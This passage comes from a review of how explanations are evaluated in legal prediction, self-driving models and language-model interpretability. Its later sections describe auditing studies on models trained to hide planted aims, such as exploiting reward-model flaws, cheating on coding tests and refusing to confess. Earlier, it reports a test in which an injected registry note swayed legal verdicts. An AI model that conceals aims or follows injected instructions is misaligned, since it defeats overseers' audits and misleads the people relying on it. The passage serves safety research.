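The researchers deleted the paragraph numbers. For the other three cues, they trained the network to predict outcomes and penalized it if a second network could recover the cue from the first network's internal activity. The table shows how well the model's top paragraphs then matched those marked by experts, on the same measure Chalkidis and colleagues used.

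| What the model predicted | Random paragraphs | Original model | All four cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was any violation (older dataset) | 28.2% | 29.7% | 34.5% |
| Which articles the applicant alleged | 36.7% | 39.1% | 44.8% |
| Which articles the state violated | 36.7% | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| Which alleged articles the state violated | 36.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% |

With standard errors of about three points, the original models were barely distinguishable from random selection. Removing the cues improved the results by four to six points and hardly changed prediction accuracy, but still fewer than half of the top paragraphs were ones an expert had marked. The method also finds only cues that someone can recognize as irrelevant. The country is difficult to classify because some fact patterns, such as prison overcrowding, are common in particular states and also matter legally.

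The older dataset also contained labeling errors. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that the Court had ruled there was no violation in only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled "no violation." Most of the other cases were inadmissible, and some contained violations that the keyword search used for labeling had missed.

### When lawyers disagree about which passages matter

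Researchers who compare an explanation with one lawyer's highlights assume that another lawyer would have highlighted much the same passages. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested this assumption with two specialists in human rights law. Both read the facts of 40 European Court cases, predicted the ruling on each article allegedly violated, and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs.

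The average agreement between the two specialists was only 0.24 out of 1, and it never exceeded 0.56. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report 0.71, but they compared each annotator with the majority, which inflates the score.

Some of the disagreement came from how the researchers set the task. Agreement was 0.09 when the Court's database had omitted the allegation in question, and 0.28 otherwise. It was also lower for Article 6, which has many parts, because the specialists did not know which part the applicant had invoked. Clearer instructions should reduce this kind of disagreement, but the Convention is deliberately abstract, and lawyers can reasonably interpret it in different ways. The specialists also said they might select the same facts and still draw different conclusions, which highlighting alone cannot show.

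There is therefore no single correct rationale to score a model against. A model that perfectly reproduced one specialist's highlighting would score only 0.24 against the other's. The study's models scored between 0.09 and 0.12, at most half that. Giving them the text of the relevant article noticeably improved their predictions but barely changed their agreement with the specialists' highlighting.

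Some rationales are unacceptable even when lawyers disagree, since neither specialist would treat the applicant's choice of lawyer as grounds for a ruling. Experts can also still evaluate rationales despite such disagreement. Namazov and colleagues had one expert extract rationales from ten cases and another judge them alongside rationales from two automatic methods. The second expert decided whether each set of passages supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient for one, so two different selections could be judged equally good. The study reports that the models' reasons differed substantially from the experts' despite strong faithfulness scores. However, ten cases and one judging expert are too few to rank the methods, and the Court had found a violation in all ten cases.

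### Predicting, persuading and giving a legal reason

A passage can predict an outcome, persuade a reader, or count as a reason in law. Consider a man who alleges that the police beat him in custody:

- "He is represented by a lawyer" may be **predictive** because of how someone assembled the dataset.
- "A doctor examined him after his release" may be **persuasive** because it sounds like evidence of injury. If the doctor found no injuries, it supports the police. Chalkidis and colleagues found that their models were easily misled by references to medical examinations in Article 3 cases.
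- "Officers beat him during questioning" is a **legal reason** if the Court accepts it as true, because Article 3 prohibits such treatment.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test whether a passage drives the model's prediction. A lawyer's approval of the passage is mostly evidence that it is persuasive. To establish that the passage gives a legal reason, someone has to identify the rule and show how the fact in the passage satisfies it.

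Some predictive factors can reflect real patterns in how courts decide. *The Judge Variable* (2025) discusses a study of refugee cases in which institutional information predicted decisions better than the applicants' credibility or their grounds for fearing persecution. Malik and colleagues removed judges' names from the Indian cases because legal experts warned that a judge's identity can strongly indicate the outcome. An explanation that cites the judge's identity could be accurate and useful to someone auditing the court for inconsistency, but no court could give it as a ground for its ruling.

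Conversely, legally sound reasoning can fail to predict what judges do. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, under nearly identical conditions. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges had.

### Do a language model's verdicts depend on the law it cites?

Language models can write out their legal reasoning and name the rule they applied. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the verdicts of seven open-weight models depended on the rule. They kept the facts fixed and changed the rule in the question, for example from Article 8 (private and family life) to Article 3. Most comparisons used 30 cases per model.

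The models usually named the authority they had been asked about, which is unsurprising because the prompt included both that authority and an instruction to name their authority. On the Article 8 and Article 3 cases, the verdict changed only 31% to 59% of the time. Some of those changes were noise, since rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested.

An unchanged verdict can also be correct, because a state may have violated both articles or neither. The team therefore looked separately at cases where the correct answers differed. In confidentiality agreements, where they swapped one contractual obligation for another, the verdict changed in 50% to 67% of such cases, though it should have changed in all of them. When it didn't change, the model got one of the two answers wrong, but the test cannot establish whether the model ignored the obligation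 or considered it and misread the contract.

In another test, replacing the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed the model's answer in at most 22% of cases. This result is weaker evidence, because the surrounding text often contained enough information to answer without the name.

The team also gave five of the models a fake registry note with an instruction to find a violation. The models did so in 73% to 96% of cases, but they would often have found one without the note. It changed 19% to 41% of their earlier verdicts, which is still too many for a system that reads documents submitted by the parties.

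The models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is not specific to law, found that models' explanations of their own answers help others predict the models' behavior. About 7% of the explanations from frontier models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two small models.

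*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes a test that does not require one correct rationale. A legally material change to a case should affect the relevant legal conclusion, and an irrelevant change should not. Lawyers must still decide which changes are material, but that may be easier than agreeing on every word that supports a ruling.

### Experiments with lawyers and judges

There is very little evidence on whether explanations help people do legal work. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, randomly assigned 206 American law students to read three legal complaints with or without highlighting. All the students also received a machine-written summary, and the highlighting showed which passages the summarizing model had given the most attention. The highlighting had no detectable effect on how the students divided their time between parts of a complaint.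 In one of the three documents, students with highlighting read in a more uniform order, but it is unclear whether that is good or bad. The analysis covered reading behavior, not the quality of the students' answers.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. Norkute and colleagues found that highlighting helped legal professionals check a summary faster and made them trust it more. Branting and colleagues came closer to testing explanations of judgments. They used highlights from a model that predicted legal decisions, but these did not demonstrably make people faster or more accurate.

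Studies with working judges have mostly examined access to AI or its recommendations. The largest, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups. One received an AI assistant and training tailored to it, another received the assistant and general training, and the third received only general training. Judges with the tailored training were more likely to adopt the assistant. But the groups differed only in access and training, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations improved decisions.

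## Tests of explanations for self-driving systems

An explanation of a self-driving car's decision could serve at least four groups of people, and each needs a different test:

- Engineers look for faults across thousands of drives, and can change the input and run the model again. The test for them is whether an explanation leads them to faults that a colleague has planted.
- Passengers may have only seconds to decide whether to relax or take over. Testing an explanation for them requires an experiment with people, and some of the explanations should be wrong.
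- Crash investigators want to know what caused one particular action. They need evidence that the car would have acted differently without the stated cause.
- Approval authorities decide whether a type of vehicle may use public roads, under rules that vary by country. They need to know how often the car causes harm in the conditions where it will operate, and whether its explanations are accurate enough to use in an inspection.

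Most published tests suit engineers best, because they use recorded driving and involve no passengers or investigators.

### What the driving datasets leave out

The driving dataset KITTI, released in 2012, contains recordings from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore, and BDD100K has 100,000 dashboard-camera videos from the United States. BDD-X and BDD-OIA add explanations to BDD100K videos. For BDD-X, people watched the videos and wrote what the driver did and why. BDD-OIA links actions such as stopping or turning left to a fixed list of 21 reasons. For both datasets, annotators inferred the reasons from the video without asking the driver, so a model that reproduces them gives plausible explanations, but these may not be faithful to how the model made its decisions.

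The position paper *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identified 647 papers that introduced real-world driving datasets, which together cover nearly 50 countries. But citations go overwhelmingly to a few of these datasets, led by KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. The authors also tested Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that generates reasons for its decisions, on recordings from India and from Northern Europe in bad weather. The model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered most. The paper shows examples of these errors but gives no failure rate.

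Recordings from any source have other gaps. They include few examples of rare events. In DriveLM, a set of questions about nuScenes scenes, "going straight" is the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next move, so a model can score well by always giving that answer. Recordings also show only what the human driver did. If a model would have turned earlier, the recording can't show what its cameras would have seen next or whether it would have hit someone.

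### Predicting a driver versus driving

In an open-loop test, the model watches recorded driving and predicts where the car will go. The usual score is the average displacement error, which is the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions over T moments:

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖predicted positionₜ − recorded positionₜ‖.

In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, usually in a simulator, so its mistakes affect what it sees next.

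De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe how a model can pass an open-loop test and fail a closed-loop one. Suppose the training images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that copies the driver can learn to brake when the light is on. It will make excellent predictions on recordings because the light and the braking nearly always occur together. When the model is in control, however, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. A faithful heatmap could reveal this shortcut, even though an open-loop score would not.

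Nvidia's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives a less extreme example, comparing two ways of generating the path in models of the same size trained on the same data. One model built the path piece by piece, and the other refined the whole path at once. Their open-loop errors over six seconds were close, at 0.68 and 0.64 meters. In simulation, the piece-by-piece model drove an average of 0.59 km between incidents, compared with 1.27 km for the other. An incident meant leaving the road or coming too close to another road user through the model's own fault. The open-loop score also counted only the best of six predicted paths, although a car can follow only one.

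Closed-loop tests have limits too. In Nvidia's simulator, the other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, so they cannot react to what the model does.

### Do the answers depend on the images?

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, were early to check driving explanations by removing parts of the image. They trained a network to predict steering and produce an attention map, a heatmap of the regions it weighted most. They then hid the highlighted regions and measured whether the steering changed. Some regions made no difference, so they dropped those from the explanation. Like a deletion score, the test could not show whether the remaining regions were good reasons to steer.

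*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applies a cruder version of this test to vision-language models. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs and 19,200 images based on DriveLM. The team tested 12 models on clean images, on images with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog or a failed camera, and on entirely black images. They rebalanced the questions so that guessing "going straight" would be right less often.

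The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a nearby object is moving. Random guessing would score about 33%, and people who saw the clean images scored 93.3%.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
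| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well with black images as with real ones. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, and Xie and colleagues found that a model could guess from these details. For instance, a car on the left of the front camera's view is more likely to be making some movements than others. The other three models did much worse with black images, so their answers did depend on the images. Two of them fell well below chance, perhaps because they sometimes declined to answer, which would be the right response to a black image.

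The results on the car's own next move are less informative. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 25.5% to 24.0% without images, but its score with images was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so removing them could hardly lower it.

The written answers are more worrying for anyone who wants explanations. Another language model graded them using a detailed rubric, and GPT-4o's answers to planning questions scored 75.8 out of 100 with images and 73.2 when it could not see the road. These models are now old, and newer ones may rely more on the images, but any benchmark that grades driving explanations should include a test without images.

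### Driving models that state their reasons

Many recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in images and write out a reason before they choose a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". A separate component then uses the images and the sentence to plan about six seconds of movement. In Nvidia's speed test, writing the reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needed for each plan, so developers have an incentive to shorten or skip it. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that in some other designs, the text and the path come from the same image features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

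Nvidia uses a simple program to check whether the reason matches the path. The program converts the path into basic maneuvers such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended maneuver from the reason. The score is 1 if both the steering and the speed match, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how a small version of Alpamayo-R1 changed as the team added rewards to its training. A language model graded the reasons from 0 to 5 by comparing them with reference reasons.

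| Training | Quality of reasons | Agreement with path | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for good reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the team rewarded the model only for good reasons, the reasons improved but matched the path less often. A developer who graded the text alone would have missed this. Rewarding agreement fixed the mismatch, although the agreement score of 0.85 is slightly inflated because the team trained the model on the same check it used for scoring. More agreement did not make the driving noticeably safer. Close encounters fell most when the team rewarded safety directly.

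Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 outputs of the newer Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, usually because the images did not support them. For example, one reason cited a car directly ahead, but the car was in the next lane. They judged 40 of 52 reasons for following another car reliable, but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes. Among the 100 outputs with reliable reasons, 26 had a path that did not carry out the stated maneuver, so only 74 of the 150 outputs (49%) had both a reliable reason and a path that matched it. The team chose scenes for variety, so this share could be quite different in ordinary driving. One person did most of the reliability labeling, though a second agreed on nine of the ten reasons that both labeled after their practice round.

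### Does the stated reason cause the action?

A model's stated reason can match its planned path without influencing it. For example, a model might see a red light, plan to stop, and separately write that it is stopping for the light. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reward-based training. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that much of the improvement did not come through the text.

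A more direct test is to edit the reason and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They kept the images fixed and reversed the decision in the text, replaced it with one from another scene, or deleted the text. Because a model may react to any change in wording, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

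effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase.

For comparison, they measured how far blanking the cameras moved the path. On Alpamayo 1.5, edits that changed the decision moved the path by 0.48 to 0.64 meters on average, or 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-R1 responded to one kind of edit but barely to the others. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Reversing the decision in the text changed ORION's path no more than paraphrasing the text did.

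Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are only weakly connected to the driving, but this may understate the connection for Alpamayo 1.5. A car without cameras can go far off course, whereas steering around the wrong side of a truck might move its path by only a meter or two. An average shift of 0.6 meters could therefore be a substantial response.

The team also compared the stated direction with the side on which the unedited path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset for AutoVLA. For Alpamayo 1.5, they matched in 71 of 155 scenes from another dataset, which is no better than chance. Road curvature may explain part of Alpamayo's result, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right still ends up to the right of its original heading. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks were more accurate when they measured the path relative to the lane.

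Other experiments with Alpamayo 1.5 disagree about how much its reasons matter:

- *VLADriveBench* (2026) found a strong influence. On an empty simulated street, inserting a false mention of a car into the reasoning made the model travel 20 meters less in about six seconds. But the simulated roads were unlike its training data, and on another route the model sometimes got stuck after inventing speed bumps and animals.
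- Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no influence. They gave the model contradictory reasons and its path did not change. They tried this on only one scene.

The Alpamayo 1.5 results are compatible if the model's stated reason affects its path in some situations but not in others. On an empty road, little besides the stated reason influences the path, and the effects of repeated edits can add up over several seconds. A crash investigator therefore should not assume that the logged reason caused the crash. If the manufacturer has kept the sensor data and the exact version of the model, the investigator can edit the reason, run the model again and see whether the path changes.

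Investigators can also change the model's input. Manalu and colleagues removed the object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from the images and filled in the background. The reason no longer mentioned the object in any case, but the new path did not always follow the new reason. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor input of Alpamayo-R1 in eight ways. When the stated reason changed, the path moved by 21.8 meters on average, compared with 4.1 meters when the reason stayed the same. This does not show that the reason controls the path, because a severe disturbance could change both.

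Chembu and colleagues also tested whether models that understand a scene better drive better. They wrote 7,285 questions about which objects affect the car now (a green light), which soon could (a pedestrian at the curb) and which are irrelevant (a parked car). The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% by chance. Accuracy barely correlated with open-loop driving error (−0.1). With only 13 models, the estimate is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that a model that answers questions about causes well can be trusted to drive well.

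### Mismatches as a warning

Stated reasons may still help detect unsafe plans, whether or not they caused those plans. Among the 100 reliable reasons that Yu and colleagues examined, the path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it did not match the reason (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 where it did (3%). The numbers are small, but checking for mismatches could catch some dangerous plans before the car carries them out.

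*Commit2Drive* (2026) describes automatic monitors in which a language model compares the driving model's reason with its path. Given only raw coordinates, the monitors had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62. Adding the path's position relative to the lane raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82. False alarms were still common, and some unsafe paths matched their reasons perfectly. The method also assumes that the reasons are sound, but a third of them were not. According to the paper, training and monitoring can encourage agreement between reason and path, but guarantees still come mainly from rule-based safeguards outside the driving model.

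### Passengers who hear a wrong explanation

In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues tested wrong explanations on 232 people in a simulated driving study. Errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. Participants also rated the car's driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. A manufacturer could therefore lose passengers' trust by adding inaccurate explanations to a car that drives well.

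If mismatches go along with unsafe plans, as they did for Alpamayo 1.5, a passenger may be right to trust the system less after a strange explanation. The study measured opinions, so it does not show whether explanations help passengers take over at the right moment, nor does it show what happens when a wrong explanation sounds convincing, which is the case most likely to cause automation bias.

### Compliance records as evidence of safety

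Once cars are on the road, authorities also have the records that companies must file. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these records do not by themselves support claims about which system is safer. Their position paper has no new safety data, but its examples are persuasive.

California has required companies to report miles driven and disengagements, the times when automated driving ends during a test. Companies choose their own routes and conditions, so one that tests on easy roads may report fewer disengagements without having a better system. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, collects crash reports, but several reports may describe the same crash. The data also do not include miles driven, so a company with more crashes may have a lower crash rate.

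A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a human driver is stronger evidence, because it compares their crashes per mile with human benchmarks. Its conclusions still depend on how well those benchmarks match the roads and conditions where the cars drove. Waymo was also involved in the study, and it has both the best data and an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to start with the claim, then specify the outcome, amount of driving, conditions and comparison needed to support it. They also want regulators to keep compliance records, which are useful for spotting failures.

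The same argument applies to logs of explanations. If a manufacturer reports that its cars' stated reasons matched their movements 95% of the time, most of the log might come from straight highways, where "keep lane" is nearly always true. The log would then provide little evidence about lane changes, where Alpamayo 1.5's reasons were often unreliable. To claim that the explanations make its cars safer, the manufacturer would have to compare incident rates with and without explanations on similar roads.

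## Interpretability of language models tested on practical safety tasks

Like driving models, language models can give good reasons for their behavior that did not cause it. This makes it harder for safety researchers to learn whether a model is deceiving its users, whether training has given it unintended aims, and whether it still holds dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share, such as how to make a biological weapon. A model that deceives people could also lie when questioned, so researchers hope to find the answers in its internal computations.

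Much of the research has used easier problems. One well-known study traced the circuit that the 2019 language model GPT-2 small uses to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model is small and the sentence has one right answer, so researchers could check the proposed circuit piece by piece. But a method that explains how a small model does a grammatical task may not find a hidden aim in a large one, where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

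### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each token of text into a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, and revises the list in layer after layer. Single numbers in the list rarely have one clear meaning, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second and much simpler network that tries to separate the concepts again. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual design:

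1. The input x is the list of activations for one token at one layer.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, z = σ(xW₁ + b₁), where σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the input from that list: x̂ = zW₂ + b₂.
4. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂, the constants b₁ and b₂, and the thresholds to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term in step 4 is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every nonzero entry of z. If λ is 0.05, a reconstruction that uses 10 entries and has an error of 5 gives a total of 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. One that uses 100 entries and has an error of 3 gives a total of 3 + 5 = 8, so training favors the first. Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with about 131,000 entries, of which only 10 or 11 were active on an average token.

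A feature is one entry of z together with the matching row of W₂. The entry measures how active the feature is on the token, and the row is the pattern of activations that the feature contributes. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Usually they give another language model the passages on which the feature is most active and have it generate a short description. They can also steer the model by setting a feature to a high value, then observe how the output changes.

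Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, described as mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase in English but not in French.

Researchers have no list of a model's true concepts to check a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features against, so they often judge an SAE by its reconstruction error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 71% of its variation, but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

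### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and released a large set of them for the Gemma 2 models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones wrapped harmful text in an innocent task, such as counting its words. The researchers then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training prompts.

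The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation at one layer by a learned weight and adds up the results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A detector that used only the best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts.

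Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better on new prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. SAEs did not do better, partly because the SAE discarded relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. Another reason may be that the model does not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

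SAEs helped the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such shortcuts probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

Other teams had similar results on deception and dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a safety organization, in which linear probes detected deceptive behavior better than SAEs did. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which suppressing SAE features removed knowledge of bioweapons less effectively than other methods did. The DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it still considers SAEs useful for exploring unexplained failures.

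### Probing on 113 datasets

One task might simply suit SAEs badly. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the original activations:

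- logistic regression, which is a linear probe that outputs a probability;
- the same regression after compressing the activations to their main directions of variation;
- nearest neighbors, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

The team imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the choices slightly lowered the average result. The team also tried conditions they thought would favor SAEs, including as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and changes in the type of text. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of them.

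An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. When their SAE probes and the baselines both used only the last token of a text, the SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too.

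The project also included a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of its apparent mistakes turned out to be mislabeled sentences. The team later found that ordinary logistic regression exposed the same errors, so the result did not show an advantage for SAEs.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two Gemma 2 models. The concepts come from the descriptions of existing SAE features. A language model wrote texts about each concept, and the methods that needed training got 144 labeled examples per concept.

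For steering, another language model gave each response separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

| Method | How it works | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model rates the text for the concept; for steering, a written instruction asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
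| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights on texts that contain the concept | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Learns a weight for each activation | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | Uses the feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
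| SAE, feature chosen with examples | Uses the feature that best separates the labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Classifies the text by the words in it | 0.914 | Not possible |

Choosing the feature with labeled examples greatly improved detection, which suggests that the descriptions were a large part of the problem, but it did not improve steering. The word-count method did about as well at detection as the best SAE result without using the model's internals, which is a reason for caution about the detection test. Many of the concepts were evidently easy to detect from vocabulary, but a deceptive answer might not be.

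Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the steering result. They matched SAE features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several sites, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. The LoRA score came from the original labels, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But better labels still seem to help, because SAE steering came close to prompting at getting the concept into the text.

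Prompting is a strong baseline for steering because developers train language models to follow instructions, and it is the method they would otherwise use. For safety, though, the comparison matters less if the model might ignore or work around the instruction.

### Looking for a planted aim

A linear probe is trained on labeled examples of what it should detect, and no such examples exist for an aim that nobody suspects. The strongest safety argument for SAEs is therefore that they might reveal something unexpected. Testing this requires an investigator who does not know in advance what there is to find.

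Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, an automatic grader, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human investigators found the objective. The successful teams could also search the training data and try prompts that might reveal it, so the exercise did not isolate the contribution of SAEs.

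People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess to their planted behaviors.

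The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Because the agent also worked with ordinary chat alone, the results measure each tool's incremental value:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many plain-text passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
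| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

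SAEs made a large difference in one case. Without extra tools, the agent found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, it noticed features for regulation and criticism of government, asked follow-up questions, and succeeded in 8 runs. But with two of the text-only tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

A tool can also produce the right clue without helping the agent. SAEs revealed features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated at programming tests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering toward honesty led models to claim faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A more capable agent or a human expert might use the tools better, so the results partly depend on how well Claude Haiku 4.5 used them.

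### What a planted aim can stand for

When researchers plant a hidden aim in a model, as when they plant a shortcut, they can measure how often a tool misses it. Such tests cannot show how often real models have hidden aims, or whether the tool would find one that arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, fairly readable part of its internals, which may make the behavior easier to find. A more capable model might also hide its aims better than these models did.

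Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behavior. The agent searched on the premise that there was something to find, and its wrong guesses were not penalized as long as another was right. A developer checking a new model does not know whether there is anything to find, and so needs to know how often the tool would flag a harmless model.

How a model is trained can also affect how well interpretability tools work on it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 existing models that had decision rules planted in them. The original models had lost some of their general ability. Those that regained more of it tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words. A tool could therefore look useless because planting the rule had damaged the model.

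Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases, which are more relevant to hospitals. One bias made a model more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third to choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. When the investigator had no tools for looking inside the model, its success depended largely on how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

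The effect of the training recipe varied across these biases. Activations revealed more about the racial bias in models with more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that were better at conversation. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the recipe with a simple adjustment, so they need to test a tool on models trained in several ways.

### Interpretability in system cards

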